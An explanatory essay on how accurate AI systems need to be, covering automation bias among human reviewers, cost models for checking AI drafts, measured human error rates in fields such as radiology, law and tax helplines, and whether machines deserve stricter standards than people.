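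Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a real system called CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times (35%).

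Automation bias looks much smaller when measured as a share of all decisions. Chanda's physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 23 of 736 decisions, about 3%. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. Those 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the 7% doesn't mean that the experts resisted 93% of the wrong advice. The catch rate depends on what people do when the machine is wrong, so figures like the 35% are more relevant.

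Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received some erroneous AI recommendations with physicians whose AI advice was free of errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the second group scored 84.9% and the first scored 14 percentage points lower. Part of that gap may exist simply because the first group received fewer correct recommendations.

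Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that didn't find it used experts doing work they knew. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of their answers, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Professionals who care about the result probably resist wrong AI advice better than volunteers, but the radiologists and dermatologists above were professionals and still showed the bias.

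### Why the catch rate can fall as systems improve

People are worse at finding things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Researchers have also found this *prevalence effect* in radiology and airport baggage screening. Its size may differ for text, but errors in AI drafts are often much rarer than one in ten.

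The errors that remain in a better model may also be harder to recognise, because the obvious ones presumably disappear first and the rest read like the correct text around them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that reviewers at leading scientific conferences missed invented references, and that in one lawsuit both the lawyer and the trial court missed invented cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language strengthens automation bias, but found no studies that had tested this directly.

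Suppose a new version of a drafting system makes errors in 2% of drafts instead of 10%, and reviewers now catch 60% of those errors instead of 90%.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 90 | 12 |
| Errors that reach the user | 10 (1%) | 8 (0.8%) |

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and human checkers catch 90% of them, so 10 reach the user. A new version makes only 20 errors, but the checkers now catch 60%, so 8 reach the user. The system makes 80% fewer errors, but only 20% fewer reach the user. If the catch rate had stayed at 90%, only 2 would have reached the user. If it had fallen below 50%, more errors would have reached the user than with the old version.

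This can happen even if the reviewers are careful and unbiased. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check each draft so as to minimise total time, including time spent later on the consequences of missed errors. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. A missed error takes *c* minutes to deal with later, and fixing one straight away takes *R* minutes. The worker should keep checking until the share of drafts with an undetected error falls to *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

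In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the worker should stop checking when the chance that a draft still contains an error falls to 0.85%. If 10% of drafts start with an error, that takes about 12 minutes per draft and means catching 92% of the errors. If 2% do, it takes about 4 minutes and means catching 58%. These catch rates are close to the invented ones above. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the better system saves 8 minutes per draft but doesn't make the final work more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the system's own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the time.

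In this model, overestimating the system's accuracy loses more time than it saves. A worker who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong, when 10% are, checks for less than a minute and lets an error through in 8.5% of drafts. That saves about 12 minutes per draft at first but adds 33.5 minutes to the total once the consequences of missed errors are included. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking figures in short financial briefs. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct. Human reviewers might behave differently.

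### When checking takes too long

When AI drafts replies to patients' messages, clinicians may have little time to check the drafts before they stop saving time. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. If clinicians use about one draft in five, spending five seconds on each of the four they don't use would cancel that saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, found that clinicians nearly always had to edit them and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

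Consultation notes take longer to write, which leaves more room for checking. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. For a doctor who would take 6 minutes to write the note unaided, the draft saves 1.5 minutes. If further checking takes longer than that, no error rate is low enough for the draft to save time, as in the break-even formula. Lijo calculates that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the time experts need to review the output also limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, however good the output is. Once experts also redo the work that fails review, the speedup is only 1.12 to 1.39 times.

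Reviewers can always save time by checking less thoroughly. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An organisation that measures only how fast its reviewers work may therefore be causing them to catch fewer errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists took between 109 and 193 seconds to check each report for errors.

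### Designs that raise the catch rate

Making errors quicker to find should help more than asking reviewers to try harder. In Lijo's model, halving *κ* halves the share of drafts that go out with an error.

The evidence that links to sources help reviewers catch errors is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, while other research found that they can increase it. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and misleading sources may have come up on harder questions. All the physicians saw the sources, so the study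 can't show whether links are better than no links. Still, it suggests that links help reviewers reject unsupported claims but may make them more likely to accept a false claim that a source appears to back.

Software can also flag the passages most likely to be wrong. *CARE* (2026) marks doubtful sentences in a medical summary and sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. For conversations between doctors and patients, it caught 87.5% of the unsupported statements by marking 13.7% of the summary, and 88.7% of the omissions by marking 29.3% of the source. Clinicians in the table above found 50.4% of omissions, so *CARE* compares well, but an AI model supplied the labels it was scored against, and a reviewer may still overlook a marked passage. For records of hospital stays, catching a similar share of omissions required marking 62% of the source, which is not much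 better than asking the doctor to read all of it. Flags could also lead reviewers to skip the unmarked parts and miss errors there.

Planted test errors address the prevalence effect by making errors seem less rare. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images, in which 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. The app mixed in test images and told users straight away whether they had labelled them correctly. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, users missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the real images but raised more false alarms. A hospital could try the same with AI drafts by planting known errors, telling the reviewer about each one afterwards, and removing any the reviewer missed. It would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, provided the planted errors resembled the real ones.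 Checking the extra errors would take up some of the reviewers' time, and results from cell images may not apply to text, so it would be sensible to run a trial first.

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors. If each independently catches 60% of errors and either can stop a draft, together they catch 84%. In the worked example, that would cut the errors reaching the user from 8 to about 3. But people tend to miss the same things. When 10% of the cell images were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the cancerous images than the average student did, because most students were missing them. Letting any one reader stop a draft avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

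The second reader could be another AI model, which is fast and may miss different errors. In the test with 200 radiology reports, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the planted errors and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25.1 seconds. In the Chinese study, DeepSeek-R1 matched the radiologists overall at 83%, but it found only 53% of the errors that added something to the report, compared with 89% for the best radiologist. Models are especially weak at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues tried eight ways of having a model judge a clinical note, and none reliably flagged notes with an omission more often than complete ones. A prompt that had the model list the facts in the conversation and check each one against the note did better, catching 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagging 6.2% of the complete ones. On notes from commercial scribes, the same method caught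 85.1% but also flagged 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. Some of those flags may have been correct, but a doctor would have to check each one.

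## How often do people doing the same work get it wrong?

The break-even formula compares an AI system with whatever people would do without it. Often they would pay a person to do the work, and people make mistakes too. The *human baseline* is the error rate of people doing the same task, scored the same way as the AI.

Suppose people get a share *h* of answers wrong and the AI gets a share *e* wrong. A correct answer is worth *v* more than no answer, a wrong one costs *c*, and using the AI instead of a person saves *s* per answer. Each extra error loses the value of a correct answer and adds the cost of a wrong one, so the AI is the better choice when (*e* − *h*)(*v* + *c*) is less than *s*. Rearranged, this is

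*e* < *h* + *s*/(*v* + *c*)

If a law firm's staff get 5% of answers wrong, then with invented values of 500 for *v*, 20,000 for *c* and 200 for *s*, the AI could be wrong up to about 6% of the time. When errors are expensive, the saving adds little and the limit is close to the staff's error rate, *h*. A firm that misjudges *h* will therefore misjudge the tolerable rate by about as much.

### Measured error rates

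Published human error rates range from under 1% to over 80%. For radiology, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) cite earlier studies of X-rays in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, and Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) checked brain scans from 67 medical organisations in Moscow for *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*. Reiter reports his student Craig Thomson's count of errors in sports journalism. The telephone helpline figures come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

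| Task | What counts as an error | Human error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading general X-rays | A wrong reading | 3–6% of examinations | Lenskjold and colleagues |
| Reading knee X-rays | Disagreeing with experts about osteoarthritis | 10–14% | Lenskjold and colleagues |
| Reading brain scans, with AI results available | Missing a bleed | 1.1% of 1,101 scans with a bleed | Khoruzhaya and colleagues |
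| The same | Reporting a bleed that isn't there | 0.2% of 2,308 scans without one | Khoruzhaya and colleagues |
| Writing a basketball report | A factual error | 1.5 per 300 words | Reiter |
| Answering general questions about individual taxes | An inaccurate answer | 83% | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
| The same for benefits | An inaccurate answer | 44% | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
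| The same for business taxes | An inaccurate answer | 46% | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |

The knee figure is strictly a rate of disagreement with experts, and experts disagree with each other too, so someone who differs from them on a borderline knee isn't necessarily wrong. An AI tool tested in the same study had an error rate of 13%, within the human range. (Staff at the Copenhagen hospital that later used it said they would tolerate fewer errors than that from AI, but how many errors people tolerate is a separate question from how many they make.)

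The brain scan figures are the lowest in the table, but they don't show how well radiologists do alone, because these radiologists could see the output of a commercial AI service before writing their reports. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms, while the AI services by themselves missed 45 and raised 293. The two other radiologists who decided the right answers could see the original reports, which may have biased them towards agreeing. They also left out any scan they couldn't agree on, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. An unaided radiologist with a full set of cases would probably do worse than 1.1%.

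The basketball figure is an average per report. If errors were scattered at random, about 78% of reports would contain at least one. The rate per claim would be much lower, under 4% if a 300-word report contained 40 checkable claims. Computer-written reports had far more errors when Thomson did this work, but those systems are now very old. Reiter sees the human figure as a sign that readers tolerate some errors in this kind of writing.

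### One helpline, several error rates

At Canada's tax agency, the human error rate depended heavily on the type of question. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the agency's helplines and asked up to five general questions per call. Only 17% of the answers about individual taxes were accurate, compared with 56% of those about benefits. Only 33% of the benefits answers were complete, so counting omissions as errors would raise their error rate from 44% to at least 67%.

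The agency had been reporting accuracy of over 87%. Much of the gap could come from the mix of questions. The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 for each subject. In the calls about individual taxes, agents were accurate 50% of the time on general questions and 93% on questions about the caller's own account, such as the progress of an application. General questions make up about a fifth of all calls. If that holds for individual taxes, overall accuracy on those calls would be about 84%, close to the agency's figure.

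The same helpline was therefore 17%, 50%, 84% or 93% accurate, depending on what people asked. The 50% is very rough because it comes from only about ten calls, a fifth of the 51 recordings. It may be higher than the 17% partly because some real callers with general questions only want another department's phone number, whereas the auditors always asked about tax. Comparing a chatbot with the 17%, as its seller would presumably like to do, would be misleading if the chatbot were going to handle mostly account questions.

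The agency's own reviewers were also sometimes lenient. In a sample of business tax calls, they rated every call accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer passed a call after checking a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

These error rates also reflect how the agency manages its staff. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45%. Agents might do considerably better with different incentives, and changing the incentives may be cheaper than buying an AI system.

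### Lawyers and AI on the same questions

A direct comparison avoids some of these problems because people and AI answer the same questions. *VLAIR*, a study published in October 2025 by the AI testing company Vals AI, made this comparison for legal research. Large law firms contributed 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. ChatGPT and three tools made for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions. So did lawyers with research experience from another US firm, who had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI.

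Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without being told who had written them. At least two people marked each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The lawyers' accuracy score in the table comes from LawNext, a legal technology news site.

| | Lawyers | AI products |
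|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 69% | 74–78% |
| Accuracy score | 71% | 78–81% |

Markers gave each of the lawyers' answers up to 3 points for accuracy. An answer got 2 points if it reached the right conclusion with small errors or gaps, 1 if its flaws cast doubt on the whole answer, and 0 if it was wrong or missing. The lawyers' accuracy score of 71% therefore doesn't mean that 29% of their answers were wrong. A group would score 67% if it earned 2 points on every question, or if it got two thirds of the questions perfectly right and the rest completely wrong. The second case would be far more dangerous for clients.

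The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products and lost more of their marks on partly correct answers. If only wrong or missing answers count as errors, the lawyers probably had the lower error rate. But some of the AI products' zeros were technical failures. Counsel Stack gave no response to four questions, and Midpage gave none to three. A missing answer is annoying but does less harm than a wrong one that someone relies on.

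The lawyers also lost marks for being brief. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The lawyers' short answer didn't properly explain the exceptions and scored 18%. The AI products gave detailed answers and scored between 80% and 100%. Vals AI thinks lawyers tend to write more direct and commercially focused answers, which can leave out parts of the reference answer. The lawyers' answer contains an omission in the sense used here only if the client needed to know the exceptions, as a trade association probably would.

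On another question, about buying through an unlicensed broker in California, the lawyers scored 100% and the AI products between 3% and 80%. The lawyers understood from the words "sponsor" and "broker" that the question was about securities, while some of the AI products answered as if it were about property. Lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI suggests that they do better where context and judgement matter.

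Vals AI reports that the AI products scored higher than the lawyers on 75% of the questions. Where AI did better, its average margin was 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, their margin was 9 points. Taken at face value, these figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but its actual lead was 5 to 9 points, so the margins must have been calculated some other way. The overall scores are safer to use.

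The selection of products may have made AI look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. vLex, one of the largest providers, did so, and Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis never took part. The lawyers could not withdraw, but they all came from one firm, so they may not represent lawyers in general.

The test also used single prompts, which isn't how people normally do legal research. Lawyers couldn't ask what a question meant, and nobody could ask an AI product to look again or give it more context. These restrictions probably lowered both scores, but it is hard to say which they lowered more. The AI answers date from July 2025, so newer products may well do better, while the lawyers' score should go out of date more slowly.

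Even so, the saving *s* for a law firm could be large, because the lawyers in the study took about 23 minutes per question on average and the AI products took seconds or minutes. But the firm can't put 29% into the formula as *h*. It would first have to decide which partly correct answers count as errors, and apply the same rule to the AI.

### Doctors and AI on the same cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing general physicians with its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. In more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

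The physicians' error rate was therefore 64% on the hard cases and 53% on the typical ones, while the AI's was 17% and 20%. The AI's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to a still very large 33, because the physicians did better on typical cases and the AI did slightly worse. The lead might shrink further in an ordinary clinic, where many patients have a common illness or none, but these results don't show whether it would.

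*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the work in more detail. The researchers turned 304 published cases into simulated consultations. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model with access to the full case revealed other findings only when the physician or the AI asked for them, and made up plausible results for tests that the original case didn't mention. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged.

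In that version, 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience were right in 19.9% of cases on average, and the best of them in 41%. MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of cases and spent less on tests and visits, on average, than the physicians did, so its lead didn't depend on ordering more tests. When cost mattered less, it was right in 85.5% of cases.

### What makes a baseline fair

People and AI should be tested on the same cases, and those cases should resemble the ones the system will handle in practice. Nori and colleagues gave the physicians only the 56 most recent cases, while the main AI figures covered all 304. The difference doesn't seem to have helped the AI, which did at least as well on the 56. A bigger problem is that no patient was healthy or had a harmless condition. The test therefore couldn't measure false alarms, and a doctor or system that always suspected a rare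 disease might do well on it but send many healthy people for unnecessary tests.

Giving the AI and the people the same information can also put the people at a disadvantage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) covers a different study, whose researchers stressed that the AI relied on text alone. Clinicians normally also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A text chat doesn't test whether a doctor would notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. If a hospital is choosing between a chatbot and an appointment, a fair test would let the doctor see the patient.

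The scoring must also treat people and AI alike. In the earlier Microsoft work, OpenAI's o3 judged the diagnoses and also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so it might have favoured answers like its own. To check this, physicians marked 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with o3 on only 5 of the 112, and thought it was too strict in 4 of those. The Vals AI study used human markers, but thorough answers seem to have scored better against its reference answers, which gives an advantage to systems that write long answers by default.

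Error rates also depend on the tools people can use. Nori and colleagues told their physicians not to use search engines, because the cases and their answers are online. That was sensible, but doctors have search engines at work. In the *Science* study, physicians who could consult reference materials scored 36% on very hard cases, compared with about 20% in the earlier version. The reference materials may explain much of the difference, though the studies may have differed in other ways. By late 2026, many professionals also use AI at work. For them, the baseline that a new system has to improve on should be a person using current AI tools.

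Whoever sets the acceptable error rate also has to choose whether to compare the AI with the average professional or the best one. The average is appropriate when patients or clients get whoever is available, as on a helpline. The best is more relevant to a specialist centre that is considering replacing its top expert. But the highest score in a small study is partly luck. If all 21 physicians had been equally good, with a 20% chance of solving each case, the luckiest would still have scored about 33% over 36 cases, the average number they completed. The actual top score of 41% suggests that some were better than others, but the top scorer would probably do worse on new cases.

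A single generalist may also be the wrong comparison. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the physicians in the *Science* study weren't specialists working together. In practice, a general physician would refer many of the hard cases to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should compete with an individual doctor or with a whole hospital team. The team is the fairer comparison for a large hospital, while a single generalist is fairer for a remote clinic with no specialist within reach.

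People who use a chatbot often have no expert to ask instead. The Canadian helplines received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 financial year, but only about 10 million reached an agent, after an average wait of 31 minutes. Many of the other callers presumably used a search engine, asked a friend or guessed. Someone who wonders late at night whether a rash is serious, or why their tomatoes are turning black, has the same options. In these cases, the fair comparison for a chatbot is the error rate of people using a search engine, which may be much higher than an expert's.

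A chatbot that makes fewer errors than a person can still do more harm than good. Suppose a correct tax answer is 10 points better than no answer, and a wrong one is 30 points worse. An agent who is wrong 83% of the time leaves callers about 23 points worse off per question, on average. A chatbot that is wrong half the time leaves them 10 points worse off, which is much better than the agent but still worse than no answer. With these invented values, a chatbot would have to be wrong less than 25% of the time to be worth offering, however bad the agents were.

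The Canadian auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it got two right. Publicly available AI tools got five right on the same questions. The public tools would pass the 25% test and Charlie would fail it, but six questions are far too few to be sure of either result.

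## Should a machine be held to a stricter standard than a person?

Comparing an AI system with people doing the same work assumes that an error matters equally whether a person or a machine makes it. Many people disagree. When a Copenhagen hospital began using an AI algorithm to diagnose osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, it misdiagnosed its first patient. The staff running the project were surprised by how sceptical they became, and they asked their colleagues how many errors would be acceptable.

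### What people say they would accept

In February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues polled staff at a hospital radiology department's morning meeting. The 44 respondents would accept errors in an average of 11.3% of knee reports written by people and 6.8% of those written by AI. The algorithm tested in the hospital had a 13% error rate, which exceeded the limit for AI, but some of the human readers tested alongside it also exceeded the limit for people.

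These figures are rough. Secretaries and administrators answered alongside radiologists, and the poll didn't record each person's job. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The researchers also excluded one person who would accept a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

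In larger surveys, specialists also set high standards for AI. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) covered 632 eye, skin and radiology specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. Of these, 64% wanted AI that screens for disease to be better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI that helps specialists make a diagnosis. Only 5–20% of each profession's members replied.

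A newer survey suggests that dermatologists may now hold AI to a slightly lower standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) report that 63% of the dermatologists in the 2019 survey wanted diagnostic AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. Among 122 Australian dermatologists in 2024, the figure was 52%, or 56% of those who answered the question. For melanoma screening by non-specialists, it was 38%.

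It may make sense to demand more from AI when a specialist will check its work, because specialists gain little from advice that is worse than their own judgement, while a screening tool may reach people whom no specialist would otherwise see. Some of these demands may therefore be about whether the AI is useful rather than whether its errors are worse than a person's.

Patients may care less about who makes an error than about how often errors happen. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of them with an eye disease that can cause blindness, to rank ways of having their scans read. Whether a person or AI read the scan first made almost no difference on average. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised an option's average score by about 1.8 points, while adding a second human reader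 raised it by 2.6 and a second AI reader by 2.4. The participants were volunteers, and about half of respondents didn't finish, so other patients may feel differently.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked people in China and South Korea whether they would accept various accident rates from self-driving cars or human drivers. Respondents found self-driving cars as acceptable as human drivers only when the cars' death rate was four to five times lower. But only about half of the South Koreans would accept even 1 death per 100,000 people a year from human drivers, though the real rate was 8.5. People evidently live with much more risk than they say is acceptable, so these answers are a poor guide to the exact limit a regulator should set.

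People demand so much of self-driving cars partly because they overrate their own driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports a survey in which the typical American thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In a later experiment, the researchers told some people about this tendency. Those people rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

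### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a person to an algorithm that does the job equally well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it that used forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every experiment, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, generally even if they had seen it beat the human. Seeing a person's mistakes didn't significantly reduce the share who chose the person.

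The aversion seems to have weakened since then. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from over 76,000 people and found a small average aversion that had almost disappeared in the most recent years. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies, though responses remained more negative in areas such as transport and public safety. Another analysis, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need a personal approach. Neither result shows what error rate people would accept, because someone can like using AI and still want it to make fewer mistakes than a person.

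### Reasons for a lower error rate

The earlier comparison between a law firm's staff and AI assumed that all errors cost the same. Suppose instead that a person's error costs *c* and a machine's costs *g*. With the other symbols as before, the AI is the better choice when

*e* < (*h*(*v* + *c*) + *s*) / (*v* + *g*)

In the law firm example, doubling the cost of a machine's error from 20,000 to 40,000 would lower the AI's limit from about 6% to about 3%. Anyone arguing for a lower limit therefore has to show that a machine's errors do more harm than a person's. If a cheap safeguard can remove the extra harm, it may be better to require the safeguard and keep the same limit.

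Confident wording can make errors more harmful because fewer people question them. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI being wrong while sounding certain. One surgeon said a junior doctor's mistake is usually detectable, for instance from the uncertainty in their voice. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in a colleague's drafts but only 60% of those in a machine's. The machine's errors get through twice as often, so its drafts would need half the error rate to produce equally accurate final documents. If marking the doubtful passages raised the catch rate to 80%, the machine's drafts could have the same error rate as the colleague's.

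AI can also make mistakes that no person would make. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that existing safeguards suit human mistakes. For example, hospital staff mark a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one. Someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it, but Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model may get something very simple wrong and sound as sure as when it is right. They propose research into building models that make more human-like mistakes, or into finding new ways to correct the unfamiliar ones. Strange errors justify a lower acceptable error rate only if they are more severe or harder to catch, and some may be easier to catch because they look ridiculous.

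Who is responsible for errors is a separate problem from how often they happen. Legal liability for machine errors was among the top three concerns in the survey by Scheetz and colleagues. A heart patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* thought that AI couldn't provide a second opinion, because only another doctor could take moral responsibility for one. A lower error rate would mean fewer victims, but each would still have trouble finding someone to hold responsible. Settling in advance who answers for errors and who pays compensation would help them more, and it can be done at any error rate.

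Uncertainty about a machine's error rate is a reason to demand a better test result. The engineer Philip Koopman argues in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* that self-driving cars should be perhaps 10 times safer than the average human before approval, because tests can't include every strange event on the road. This margin protects against a test that makes the car look safer than it is. It doesn't mean that a death caused by a machine is 10 times worse than one caused by a person, and the margin could shrink as the evidence improves.

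### Errors that strike together

Two women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* worried that AI's mistakes could be catastrophic because they are systematic. A flaw in an AI model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day affects only a few patients.

Suppose two systems each write 10,000 notes a day for a health service, and each gets 1% of them wrong on average. The first makes errors independently, so about 100 notes are wrong every day. The second makes no errors on most days, but on 1 day in 50 a fault makes half its notes wrong. Suppose also that staff can correct up to 200 errors a day before those errors harm anyone.

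| | Independent errors | Errors that strike together |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 100 | 100 |
| Errors on a bad day | about 130 | 5,000 |
| Average harmful errors per day | 0 | 96 |
| Average harmful errors per day if staff stop a faulty system after 1,000 notes | 0 | 6 |

The second system is far more dangerous, although its average error rate is the same. A test on one random day would have a 98% chance of finding no errors.

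Stopping the system early cuts the harm from 96 errors a day to 6. For a lower error rate alone to do the same, the bad days would have to be 16 times rarer. Stopping early also takes fairly little checking. If someone checked 20 of the first 1,000 notes each day and noticed only 60% of the errors, they would still find at least one on 99.9% of the bad days. Errors that occur together are therefore a strong reason to check daily and have a way to switch the system off. Without those safeguards, they are also a good reason to require a much lower error rate.

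Errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. If all 100 daily errors affected the 100 patients taking a particular drug, every one of them would have a wrong note, but the average error rate would still be 1%. A check of 20 notes would usually miss this. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such concentrations of errors and argues that users find them hard to predict. The health service would have to test important groups separately and set a limit for each.

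Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Some of that difference may come from weak models outvoting strong ones.

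People make similar mistakes too, but probably less often. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites typical figures of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

A person and a model may make a better pair than two models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), human committees and AI were about equally accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. When a human committee was paired with a model, at least one of them was right in 78–79% of cases, compared with 75% for two models. The gain is modest and depends on knowing which of the two to believe. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that doctors and AI may both fail on unusual cases, and recommends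 that hospitals measure how often both get the same case wrong.

### The harm of refusing a useful system

A stricter standard for machines can leave people worse off. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 knee X-rays, and its radiologists have time to read only 700, with a 10% error rate. They get 630 right and leave 300 patients without a diagnosis. An AI with a 13% error rate could read all 1,000 and get 870 right. If it read only the 300 that the radiologists couldn't, they would get 891 right between them. A shortage of experts is a good reason to accept a slightly worse system for patients who would otherwise go without a diagnosis, but not for everyone else. Lenskjold and colleagues likewise conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it maintains reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments.

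The best-known version of this argument concerns self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2017 report in which the research organisation RAND estimated that allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and experience in real traffic would help developers improve them.

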